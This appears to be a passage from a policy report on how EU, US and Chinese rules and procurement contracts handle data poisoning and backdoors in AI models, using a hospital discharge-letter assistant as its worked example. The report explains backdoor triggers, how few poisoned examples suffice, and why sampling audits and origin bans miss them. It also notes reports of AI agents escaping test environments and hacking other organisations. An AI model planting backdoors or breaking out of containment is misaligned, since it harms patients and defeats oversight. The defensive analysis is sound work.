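Training a base model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ floating-point operations, or about 7% of the threshold. The developer of such a model has no duty under the Act to protect it against tampering. The developer of a model above the threshold must provide adequate cybersecurity, assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission.

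Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, including where its data came from, and calls for developers to protect that documentation from unintended changes. The safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, covers controls on access to the weights, background checks on staff who could reach them, and checks of the training data for signs of tampering. It does not prescribe a method for the data checks or specify how small an attack they should detect.

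The Code is voluntary. European Union lawmakers describe such codes as having limited legal effect, and a developer that follows one is not legally presumed to comply. The Code's main weakness on backdoors is that the part on tampering does not cover the smaller open models that a hospital's vendor is likely to use.

### When fine-tuning makes a company the model's provider

The vendor is already the provider of the assistant. It could also become the provider of the underlying model, with the duties just described, if it changed that model enough. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at changes that use more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. A company that exceeds this threshold must provide documentation and a training summary only for its own changes.

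The vendor is far below this threshold. For the same model, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the threshold is about one-third of the base model's 15 trillion tokens, or 5 trillion. If the vendor's 80,000 examples average 1,000 tokens and it trains on them three times, it processes 240 million tokens, about 1/20,000 of the threshold.

This threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of backdoor risk, because fewer than 100 examples were enough to plant a backdoor in the fine-tuning experiments. A company that fine-tunes an open model and passes it on without a particular product in mind may fall below the threshold and also not be responsible for any high-risk system. A vendor further down the supply chain would then have to get the records through a written agreement.

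### Fines

A provider that breaks the high-risk rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to deployers, developers of general-purpose models and, since the Omnibus, breaches of the rules on supplier agreements. The fine for supplying false information to the authorities is up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine under the high-risk rules is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. If the vendor has a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000, compared with €300 million for a model developer with a turnover of €10 billion. Each country decides how far it can fine public bodies, which may include the hospital group.

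### The draft cybersecurity standard

A technical standard could settle much of what Article 15 leaves open. The draft *prEN 18282* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI. According to its scope, it will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. Its definition of model poisoning mentions backdoors, and its definition of data poisoning also includes data that a model looks up while in use.

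The draft has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning, each organized around the five verbs in Article 15(5). The table illustrates how the vendor might apply them. Its examples do not come from the draft.

| Aim | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Two people approve each change to the examples | Check the base model's signature |
| Detect | Screen all 80,000 examples and read a sample | Run a scanner with a published detection rate |
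| Respond | Stop training and freeze the files | Withdraw the assistant |
| Resolve | Remove the writer's examples and retrain | Change to another base model |
| Control | Require a nurse to approve every draft | Give the assistant no power to send letters |

Another clause, less than a page long, covers tests of resistance to poisoning. Unlike the clause on adversarial testing, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model, it has no separate parts on designing the tests or on what the attacker knows. Those questions matter just as much for poisoning, since a scanner for fixed phrases may miss other triggers.

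The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in its technical documentation. Some such allowance is necessary because the vendor cannot audit pretraining data that the developer keeps secret, and a rule that required this would exclude almost every base model. In a good justification, the vendor would explain what it asked for, what the developer refused, which tests it ran instead and what those tests would miss. It would be a poor justification to say that detection methods are still immature, because that is true of nearly all of them and could excuse doing nothing.

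For a medical device, an outside body normally assesses the documentation, including the justification, before the product goes on sale. Most providers of systems with a listed use, such as credit scoring, assess their own compliance, so an authority might see the justification only after something has gone wrong.

CEN-CENELEC warn that the text is not yet a European Standard and may change. The public enquiry ran from May to July 2026, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, accepted comments until 15 July. A formal vote comes next, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. The draft was due to enter the enquiry in August 2025 but did not do so until May 2026. A similar delay would push publication to about September 2027, less than three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

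Once the standard is published and cited in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the requirements covered there. Until then, the vendor can use the draft as a checklist but not as proof of compliance.

### A European standard that already exists

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EN 304 223, 2026) is a voluntary standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) that sets basic security requirements for AI and is already in force. It grew out of a voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025. According to *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, the standard has 13 principles across five stages of a system's life and names data poisoning among the threats. The standard does not cover systems that academics build only for research.

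The UK code is more specific about provenance than the AI Act. It tells developers to document where public training data came from, because they will probably discover any poisoning only after training, if at all. It recommends recording the web address and time of each download. The code also tells developers to publish hashes of model components they share with others.

A company that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice, assess the risk and put other safeguards in place. This resembles the allowance in prEN 18282, but this requirement starts from the component the company chose to buy, so the company must consider whether a better-documented one was available.

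Following EN 304 223 does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, and neither it nor the UK code sets a detection rate. EN 304 223 is still the better starting point for the hospital group in 2026, because it is finished and applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The group could require it now and add prEN 18282 once that standard is final.

### What each organisation would owe

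The table applies if the assistant is a high-risk medical device, it is first sold after the deadline, and its base model is a general-purpose model below the threshold for systemic risk.

| | Hospital group | Vendor | Base model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No duty as deployer | Manage the origin, labelling, errors and gaps of its data | Publish a summary of the training content |
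| Poisoning and tampering | Follow the instructions and have competent staff oversee the assistant | Take measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate | No specific duty |
| Records | Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Write technical documentation and instructions for use | Document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, unless its licence is free and open-source |
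| Supplier agreements | No duty | Make one with the developer and probably with the contractor | Make one with the vendor |
| A suspected backdoor that endangers patients | Stop using the assistant, and tell the vendor and the authorities | Correct or withdraw it, warn customers and authorities, and report serious incidents, including some near misses, under device law | Give whatever help its agreement with the vendor specifies |
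| Start of duties | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models; 2 August 2028 for the agreement |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, with national rules for public bodies | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower for a smaller company | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

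## What American and Chinese rules and purchase contracts require

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. Its most specific federal provisions on poisoned training data are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defence law enacted on 18 December 2025. They cover AI that the Department of Defense uses or buys, so they do not directly protect hospital patients. But the department buys so much that its requirements may become standard in other industries, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

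### Sections 1512 and 1513 of the defence act

Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a cybersecurity policy for all the department's AI. The policy must address threats including model tampering, supply chain attacks and malicious code in model files, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems so that they withstand "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The Secretary also had to review how well current practices work and report to Congress by 31 August 2026.

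The section does not mention data poisoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a summary for members of Congress, lists it among the risks the policy must address, but this seems to come from section 1513. The omission probably makes little difference, since a poisoned dataset from a supplier is a supply chain attack on any ordinary reading of the term.

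Section 1513 requires the Secretary to develop a framework of security standards and best practices for the AI that the department buys, covering data poisoning, insider threats, tampering, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), it applies to a system's weights, source code and evaluation software, and to the "data used in the development of such system". That wording covers pretraining data more clearly than the EU's Article 10 does.

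The Secretary must match the level of security to the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with a system. The framework must also give priority to the most capable systems, because attackers are likely to want them most. This priority makes sense for theft, but someone who wants to plant a backdoor may prefer a small model with an important job, such as sorting radar contacts into friendly and hostile. If officials rank systems by capability alone, that model could get the lightest checks. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) warns that insiders or outsiders could poison training data to plant a trigger in military models "of any size".

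### How the framework would reach contractors

The framework binds companies only once the department writes it into its contracts. Section 1513 directs the Secretary to do this by amending the department's purchasing rules (DFARS) or by "similar action". The requirements would then apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the department.

If a company fine-tunes a model that recognises ships for the Navy and pays a contractor to label the pictures, the company would have to meet the requirements. The labelling contractor has no agreement with the department, so it would have no duty to meet them unless the new rules or its contract with the company passed that duty on. Yet the contractor's staff may be best placed to poison the data.

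The framework must build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses how defence contractors protect certain sensitive data. This saves companies from learning a second system. However, a contractor with strong passwords and locked server rooms could still train its model on a poisoned web page, because protecting data from theft doesn't involve checking whether it was clean to begin with.

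Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing the framework. Crowell & Moring note that CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and was not final until autumn 2025. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, says in its analysis *FY 2026 NDAA* that provisions that depend on new purchasing rules can take two to four years or longer. Counting from December 2025, that would be the end of 2027 at the earliest.

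### Weighing security against speed

When the Secretary writes the contract requirements, he must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. There is a reasonable case for this, since a thorough audit takes time, and soldiers may be in danger if they have to use an older system while they wait. Requirements that only the largest companies can afford would also leave the department with fewer suppliers.

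An official can estimate how long an audit will take and what it will cost, but nobody can say how many backdoors it will prevent, because there are no confirmed cases from which to estimate a rate. If officials treat this unknown benefit as zero, they will reject almost every check.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the department to favour speed, citing a 9 January strategy memo in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They urge Congress to examine whether the department's cost-benefit analysis is rigorous. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, agrees that the department tolerates more risk than Congress, but finds the two closer on cybersecurity because Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it securely.

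Comparing a model's hash with the developer's takes minutes, so the department could require it for every model. It could reserve slower checks, such as reading thousands of training examples, for systems whose errors could kill someone.

### What has happened since the act passed

Neither section requires the department to publish its policy or report, so the public may never see them. In July 2026, after the policy was due, Basumallik and colleagues still described the section 1513 framework as something to watch for. The only fixed date in section 1513 was 16 June, when the department owed Congress a progress update.

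The Pentagon has also paused part of the rollout of CMMC, the scheme that the framework is meant to extend. On 13 July it suspended the second phase, which was due to start on 10 November, and began a review to reduce the burden on companies, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an August commentary in the Washington Examiner. The commentary says the administration aims to cut bureaucracy while keeping the security requirement real. For now, a company that wants to sell AI to the department has better reason to follow the National Security Agency's (NSA) published advice on data security than to wait for the framework.

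ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that section 1513 gives vendors a commercial reason to guard against poisoned training data. ARI is an advocacy group that campaigned for the provision. The argument is plausible, but the incentive depends on the department rejecting suppliers that fail the requirements, which it cannot do until the requirements exist.

A third provision, section 1533, may matter more for testing. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), it requires a framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models across the department, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028.

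A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The number of users is a particularly poor guide to the danger from a backdoor. For example, the threshold would exclude a model that recommends targets to 40 officers but include one that helps 5,000 clerks with travel forms.

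### What Congress may add

The bill for fiscal 2027 would create a programme within the department for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The subcommittee text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* defines a vulnerability to include a weakness that could result in "unauthorized or unintended behavior", which describes a backdoor well. It also counts near misses as incidents. For the most serious problems, the department would have to write a plan to correct them and confirm that it had made any fixes in the plan before continuing to use the system.

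The programme would protect people who report a problem in good faith, including employees of subcontractors at any level. In the Navy example, a worker at the labelling contractor who noticed a colleague mislabelling ships with a certain marking could tell the department directly, even though the worker has no contract with the department.

The same text sets a goal of making new AI systems available on the department's platforms within 30 days of public release. The process would include adversarial testing and supply chain risk assessments. A month is long enough to verify signatures and run a scanner for fixed triggers, but far too short to search a large model's pretraining data. The department would therefore depend on searches the developer had already done.

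The House passed its bill, including the reporting programme, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending (Defense Daily's *Kaine*), but lawmakers had not agreed on spending totals by early December (Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*).

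Two separate Senate bills deal with contractors more directly. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, defines a "covered incident" to include poisoned training or fine-tuning data, the discovery of a backdoor, and tampering with standing instructions, evaluation software or saved copies of the weights. For the riskiest uses, such as support for lethal targeting, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the system had been tested realistically, and under adversarial conditions "where feasible".

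Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed the other bill in October. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the department who has access to their weights and training, and report any sabotage of their data or models. They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents and seven days to report material vulnerabilities. Every 90 days, they would also have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

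A duty to report a backdoor applies only once somebody has found it, so neither reporting deadline would give a company a reason to look harder. A company that searched thoroughly would just have more to report. The $100 million limit would also leave out most smaller firms that fine-tune models for a particular task. Neither bill had become law by early December.

### Banning models by country of origin

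The 2026 defence act also excludes some models because of where they come from. Section 1532 bars the department from using models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, or from companies linked to its funder, High Flyer. Section 6604 removes DeepSeek from intelligence systems. The Secretary can grant exceptions to section 1532 for purposes such as research or counterterrorism.

Accounts differ on how far section 1532 goes beyond DeepSeek. The Congressional Research Service describes a ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Kraus writes that the Secretary only has to consider issuing guidance to restrict such systems. Kraus seems more likely to be right, because his account is more detailed and the Research Service's summary also appears to misdescribe section 1512. The difference matters to any contractor that has built a product on another Chinese company's open-weight model.

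The case for a ban is that no other check is reliable against a developer that plants a backdoor in its own model. If a hostile government can pressure the developer, a buyer may reasonably decide that no amount of testing will make the model safe enough for a weapons system. A ban is also easy to apply when the model's origin is clear. CrowdStrike added to the worry by finding that DeepSeek wrote less secure code when prompts contained politically sensitive words, although CrowdStrike found no proof that this was intentional.

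But a ban addresses only one of the five attackers in the threat model, and only when that attacker is in a listed country. It would still allow an American model trained on 250 poisoned web pages, or one fine-tuned on examples from a dishonest American contractor. State-coordinated Chinese news has also reached open datasets that any developer can use. Officials who treat an approved country as proof of safety may skip checks that would have found a problem.

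A ban may also exclude a model that outsiders can inspect and leave buyers with one that they cannot. Anyone can scan an open-weight Chinese model for backdoors, but an American developer that sells access over the internet may not release its weights. The buyer then has more evidence about the Chinese model, even if it has more reason to distrust that model's developer.

A buyer also cannot enforce a ban without evidence of a model's origin. Suppose an American company downloads a Chinese open-weight model, fine-tunes it and sells it under an American name. If the company leaves the original model out of the provenance record, the product will look domestic and the buyer cannot apply the ban.

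The two approaches work best together. A defence ministry could refuse models from developers that a hostile state can control and still require hashes, data audits and tests for every model it accepts. A hospital faces fewer state attackers and may have less to fear from a foreign developer than from careless record-keeping by a local one. The hospital group in the example could test the base model more because of its origin, rather than accept or reject it on origin alone.

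### Medical devices, banks and the electricity grid

Outside defence, American supervision depends on the industry. The table separates rules that companies must follow from advice that they may decline to follow.

| Industry | Binding rule | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials | An FDA draft from January 2025 recommends describing the training data and names data poisoning as a threat |
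| Banks | A bank must notify its federal regulator of a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours | Joint guidance from 2023 recommends vetting suppliers, negotiating audit rights and considering subcontractors |
| Electricity | Operators of important grid systems must verify the source and integrity of certain software, if the supplier provides a way to do so | Principles from CISA and its partners, published in December 2025, cover AI in industrial control systems |

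None of these binding rules requires anyone to search training data for poisoned examples. The FDA's rule comes closest to requiring a provenance record. But if the hospital group's vendor sold its assistant in the United States as a medical device, the vendor could meet this rule without saying who wrote its 15,000 contractor examples.

The grid rule would catch a model file swapped after the supplier signed it, but not a backdoor already in the file when it was signed. The banking rule applies after something has gone wrong, and a fraud detector with a backdoor that approves payments of one specific amount might never cause an incident that anyone recognises as a computer-security problem.

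The guidance is more useful on backdoors and has some practical effect, even though it is not law. A bank examiner can ask how the bank vetted the company that supplied its fraud detector, and a bank with no answer will have a harder examination. An FDA reviewer can likewise ask a manufacturer for more information about its data. But a company that disagrees with guidance may use another method, and neither document specifies the smallest attack a check should detect.

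### State laws on the largest developers

Several American states now regulate developers of the most advanced models. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Training the base model in the hospital example took about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, less than 1% of that threshold, so its developer would have no duties under this law for that model.

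A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes. This covers an insider who edits the weights, but does not clearly cover someone who poisons web pages before the developer collects them, because the weights then change through authorised training. Developers must also report certain safety incidents, including unauthorised changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury.

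New York has passed a similar law. Basumallik and colleagues compare both states' laws to section 1533 of the defence act, in which Congress required a framework but did not say how well a model must perform. A developer can therefore comply with a framework that hardly mentions training data, as long as the developer is honest about what it does.

Illinois SB 315 adds audits, but whether they cover data integrity depends on what the auditor must check. If the auditor only has to confirm that a developer follows its own framework, the audit will cover the training data only where the framework includes a promise about it. A developer that promised to search for poisoned documents could then fail an audit that it would have passed by promising nothing. The state could close this gap by requiring developers to state in their frameworks which methods they use to search the data and the smallest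 attack those methods can detect.

### China's numbers for sampling training data

China has gone further than the EU or the United States in setting numerical criteria for inspecting training data. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which has applied since November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services that companies offer to the public in China. "GB/T" standards are formally voluntary, but companies use this one to prepare the security assessment that regulators expect before a public launch.

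The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. That document required people to check at least 4,000 items chosen at random from all the training data, with at least 96% passing. It also required software to check at least 10% of the data, with at least 98% passing. The new standard still judges a dataset by the pass rate of a random sample.

An item fails if it contains one of 31 listed risks, most of which concern unlawful or harmful content, such as incitement against the state, discrimination or violations of privacy. The sample works well for detecting such content. If 5% of a dataset were unacceptable, the 4,000 sampled items would include about 200 bad ones on average, and the dataset would fail more than 99% of the time.

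The same sample is nearly useless against a backdoor in pretraining data. If one document in a million is poisoned, roughly the share in the largest model of the October 2025 experiment, the chance that 4,000 items include even one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.4%.

An inspector would need about three million items for a 95% chance.

The pass rate is a bigger problem than the sample size. Suppose an inspector applied the rule to the vendor's 80,000 fine-tuning examples, 100 of which were poisoned. A sample of 4,000 would contain about five poisoned examples on average. Even if the inspector recognised and rejected all five, 99.9% of the sample would pass, and the dataset would be accepted because the rule allows up to 160 failures. In practice the inspector would probably reject none of them, because a discharge letter without a fever warning contains nothing unlawful.

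The software check has the same weakness. A ten per cent sample of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents would include about 25 of them, but a search for banned topics would probably not flag documents that only link a trigger to gibberish. Even if it flagged all 25, the pass rate would not visibly change.

Fixed numbers still have advantages, because a company in China knows how many items to read and a regulator can check whether it read them. Under the EU's "where appropriate", companies and regulators may have to wait for a court to decide what is required. A regulator could adapt the fixed-number approach to backdoors by requiring a sample from each source large enough to find 50 poisoned examples and treating a single planted example as grounds for an investigation. It would also have to require a search for repeated phrases.

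### Contract terms for the hospital group

The American and Chinese rules give the hospital group little direct help, and its duties under the EU AI Act do not include checking for backdoors. It can still ask for most of the checks in its contract, and the best time to ask is before it signs. The group's records supply 75% of the vendor's examples, so the vendor has a reason to agree to terms that it would refuse an ordinary customer.

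Lawyers have begun to publish lists of such terms. One on the legal site Mondaq, written for manufacturers, covers a bill of materials, notice of changes, audit rights, preservation of evidence, and terms that suppliers must pass on to their subcontractors. The table applies these terms to the assistant.

| Term | What the hospital group could probably get | What it probably could not get |
|---|---|---|
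| Bill of materials | The base model's version and hash, and an entry for each source of examples | A list of the base model's pretraining data |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' warning before the vendor changes the weights, the examples or the standing instructions | Notice of past updates to the commercial model that wrote 5,000 examples |
| Audit rights | An outside auditor's access to the contractor's 15,000 examples, and a trial of the vendor's screen | Access to the base model developer's data or systems |
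| Terms passed on to subcontractors | The labelling contractor's list of writers, perhaps for a fee | Promises from the base model's developer beyond its public licence |
| Preserved evidence | A saved copy of every released version, with its hashes and training examples | Records that nobody made at the time |

The right-hand column mostly concerns companies with which the vendor has no real bargaining power. That may change in 2028, when the AI Act's rule on supplier agreements starts to apply. Until then, the group could ask the vendor to choose a base model whose developer publishes more about its data, or accept the gap and record why.

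For the bill of materials, Mondaq recommends that the vendor promise "materially accurate and complete" records. A vendor might argue that 100 undocumented examples among 80,000 are too few to be material. The contract could instead define any source of 20 or more examples as material, since 20 is the smallest number that planted a working backdoor in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments.

The vendor should give notice of changes before they reach patients. The group could use the 30 days to compare the new version with the old one and repeat its tests. Some security fixes cannot wait that long, so the contract could allow a shorter period for emergencies if the vendor first saves the version it is replacing. The vendor should also say which data it used in any retraining, because the group could not learn who wrote the new examples from a notice of "improved performance" alone.

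A contract that grants a right to audit should state what the audit must be able to find. If it only promises "reasonable access", the vendor could show the auditor a few dozen examples in a meeting. The hospital group could specify its own target of 50 poisoned examples and the right to mix test examples into a copy of the data. Reading 4,800 examples takes about 160 hours, which is expensive for one buyer. If ten hospital groups used the same assistant and shared the work, each would pay for 16 hours.

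Timing also matters for terms that subcontractors must follow. The labelling contractor delivered its examples before the hospital group was involved, under a contract that may not mention a list of writers. The vendor may have to pay for the list or accept something less, such as a code number for each writer, with the contractor keeping the names. Code numbers are enough to find all of one person's work, and they avoid sending 40 people's names to every customer.

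Preserving evidence is cheap. If each version of the model takes up 16 gigabytes and the vendor releases one a month for five years, the 60 versions total 960 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The contract should require the vendor to keep every version for as long as the group uses the assistant and for some years afterwards, and should forbid it to overwrite any version under investigation. The patient records among the training examples need stricter protection, and the group may prefer to keep that part of the archive itself.

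A vendor may refuse to disclose something because it is a trade secret. Mondaq suggests three alternatives: an outside security review, disclosure to a few named people under a confidentiality agreement, or escrow, in which a neutral company holds the documents and releases them under agreed conditions. Escrow would suit the vendor's training code, which the group needs only if something goes wrong. An outside review suits the fine-tuning examples better, because someone should read them before patients depend on the assistant. None of these helps with the pretraining data, because the vendor does not have it.

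Mondaq also warns that a vendor's own statements may not be strong enough evidence for a lawsuit or a forensic investigation. A vendor can also be honestly mistaken. The group should therefore keep the right to test what it receives, for example by having the vendor trace 60 random examples back to their writers. If it can get only two of the five terms, it should choose the bill of materials and preserved evidence, because it can arrange an audit later only if the vendor has kept the data.

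## Enforcing the requirements

Suppose that in 2029, once the AI Act's duties for medical devices apply, an inspector from a national device authority visits the hospital group's vendor to check its claims about the training data. The vendor has declared that it trained the assistant on 80,000 examples from three sources, audited them for poisoning and found none.

The law gives the inspector a good start. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the authority full access to its documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary for the authority's work. Access to the data may be remote.

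### Too much data to read

The inspector can quickly check some of the declaration by comparing the dataset's hash with the signed one and asking the vendor to trace a few dozen examples to their writers. Checking the audit is harder. Reading 4,800 examples takes about 160 hours, so an authority that did this for 50 vendors a year would need 8,000 hours, or about five people working on it full-time. They would have to be clinicians, because few others would notice a missing fever warning.

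Examining how the vendor did its audit makes more sense than repeating it. The inspector can ask which examples the vendor's screen flagged, who reviewed them and how long they took. If one reviewer cleared 889 flagged letters in four hours, they averaged about 16 seconds on each, and the inspector has good reason to doubt the result.

None of this covers the pretraining data. The vendor cannot hand over trillions of tokens it never had, and no inspector could read that many anyway. Someone would have to search them by machine, probably on the developer's computers.

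### Trade secrets and copyright

The inspector may see the source code only after making a reasoned request. The code must be necessary for judging whether the system complies, and the inspector must have exhausted tests and checks of the data and documents or found them insufficient. This order protects trade secrets, but it can delay the discovery of tampering in the code. A script that adds 50 examples just before training would leave the frozen dataset looking normal, and the inspector would have to check that dataset before seeing the script.

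The same access rules do not mention the model's weights, but EU product law lets authorities obtain a sample of a product and reverse-engineer it. The inspector can therefore probably get a copy of the assistant and run a scanner on it.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one purpose of the public training summaries is to help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. This gives developers that expect lawsuits another reason to keep their lists of sources vague, and vague lists are of little use to someone looking for poisoned web pages.

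A regulator could ask for a short public summary for copyright holders and a full list of addresses and download times that only inspectors see. Authorities must keep what they obtain confidential. Developers may still fear that a court will order them to produce the full list, and some might prefer not to keep one.

### Base models from abroad

If the base model's developer is outside the EU, the inspector will probably have to go through the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request a developer's documentation on their behalf, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Before the Digital Omnibus amended the Act, *Article 75* gave the AI Office 30 days to supply any information it considered relevant, provided the authority had first tried to get the information itself.

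The developer of the model behind the hospital group's assistant is exempt from keeping that documentation, because the model is open-source and below the threshold for systemic risk. The developer does not need a representative in the EU either. The AI Office might therefore have nothing to pass on except the public summary.

If a developer refuses to cooperate, the Commission can in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall its model, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, citing the German technology site Heise. That would hurt a company that sells access over the internet. It would have much less effect on an open-weight model, because nobody knows who has downloaded it and the copies would keep working. The developer might also be a university group that no longer exists, and the vendor has no contract with it to enforce.

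The inspector can still hold the vendor responsible for its choice of model, and can check whether the vendor asked the developer about the data and whether a better-documented model was available. Open weights also help enforcement because the authority can test them without anyone's permission. If 200 products use the same base model, the authority can scan that model once and share the result with all 200 vendors.

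### Small vendors and scarce inspectors

Suppose the vendor's audit takes 160 hours of reading, 30 hours on the flagged examples and 40 hours of an engineer's time. At €60 an hour, the total is €13,800. That is 0.07% of turnover for a vendor with sales of €20 million, but 2.8% for a start-up with sales of €500,000.

Letting the start-up read half as many examples would save it €4,800. But if 50 of its 80,000 examples were poisoned, the chance that the sample included at least one would fall from 95% to 78%. Patients face the same danger whatever the vendor's size, so it would be better for small vendors to share an auditor or for the authority to publish free screening tools.

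Qualified inspectors are also in short supply. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced 38 more (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office and the national authorities (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). Most of these people will be busy with the largest developers, so each national authority will need its own staff who understand both medicine and training data.

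Ireland's data protection regulator supervises many of the largest technology companies in Europe, and its record gives an idea of what to expect from enforcement. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) says the regulator dealt with about 180 AI products and services from 2021 to 2025, or about 36 a year. The companies usually gave it access voluntarily. It made recommendations but did not certify that any product complied with the law, and 95% launched without delay. A regulator can improve products this way, but it depends heavily on what companies choose to show it.

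### Proving that the vendor was negligent

If the inspector finds a backdoor the vendor missed, that alone does not show that the vendor was careless. If 100 of the 80,000 examples were poisoned, and readers recognised half of the poisoned examples they read, a vendor that read 2,400 examples would still miss the attack 22% of the time, and one that read only 100 would miss it 94% of the time.

If nine in ten vendors did the larger audit, about two-thirds of the missed backdoors would be at vendors that had done it:

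(0.9 × 0.22) / (0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.94) ≈ 68%.

The better evidence of carelessness is what the vendor did before anyone knew about the backdoor. An inspector can show that a vendor never checked its base model's hash, or that it ignored a reviewer's warning. It is much harder to show that a vendor should have used a particular scanner, because researchers disagree about how well scanners work. A regulator that wants to penalise carelessness should therefore state the minimum checks in advance and require dated records of them.

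### What the European Commission has done so far

Nobody can yet enforce the EU AI Act's duty to protect high-risk systems against data and model poisoning, because that duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Enforcement so far concerns developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents from them, evaluate their models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

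The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks, sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on them on 26 August.

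Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission treats such requests as a step before a possible formal investigation (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). A developer that ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined.

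The second set is the closest the Commission has come to enforcing provenance requirements. It suggests that many developers had not met even a fairly light duty a year after the duty began, although those with older models have until August 2027 to comply. Even complete summaries would not be detailed enough to expose a small attack.

The next step may be formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a Bloomberg report from early December, cites unnamed people who expect the proceedings to open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The cases concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, and nobody has alleged poisoned data. They could still set a useful precedent, because the Commission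 may have to show that a developer assessed its own risks badly.

The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' statements, according to etailment. These could help a great deal in finding backdoors if developers have to supply the weights. If the Commission can only query a model, it will have the same limited access as the auditors who could not find a hidden objective without the weights or training data.

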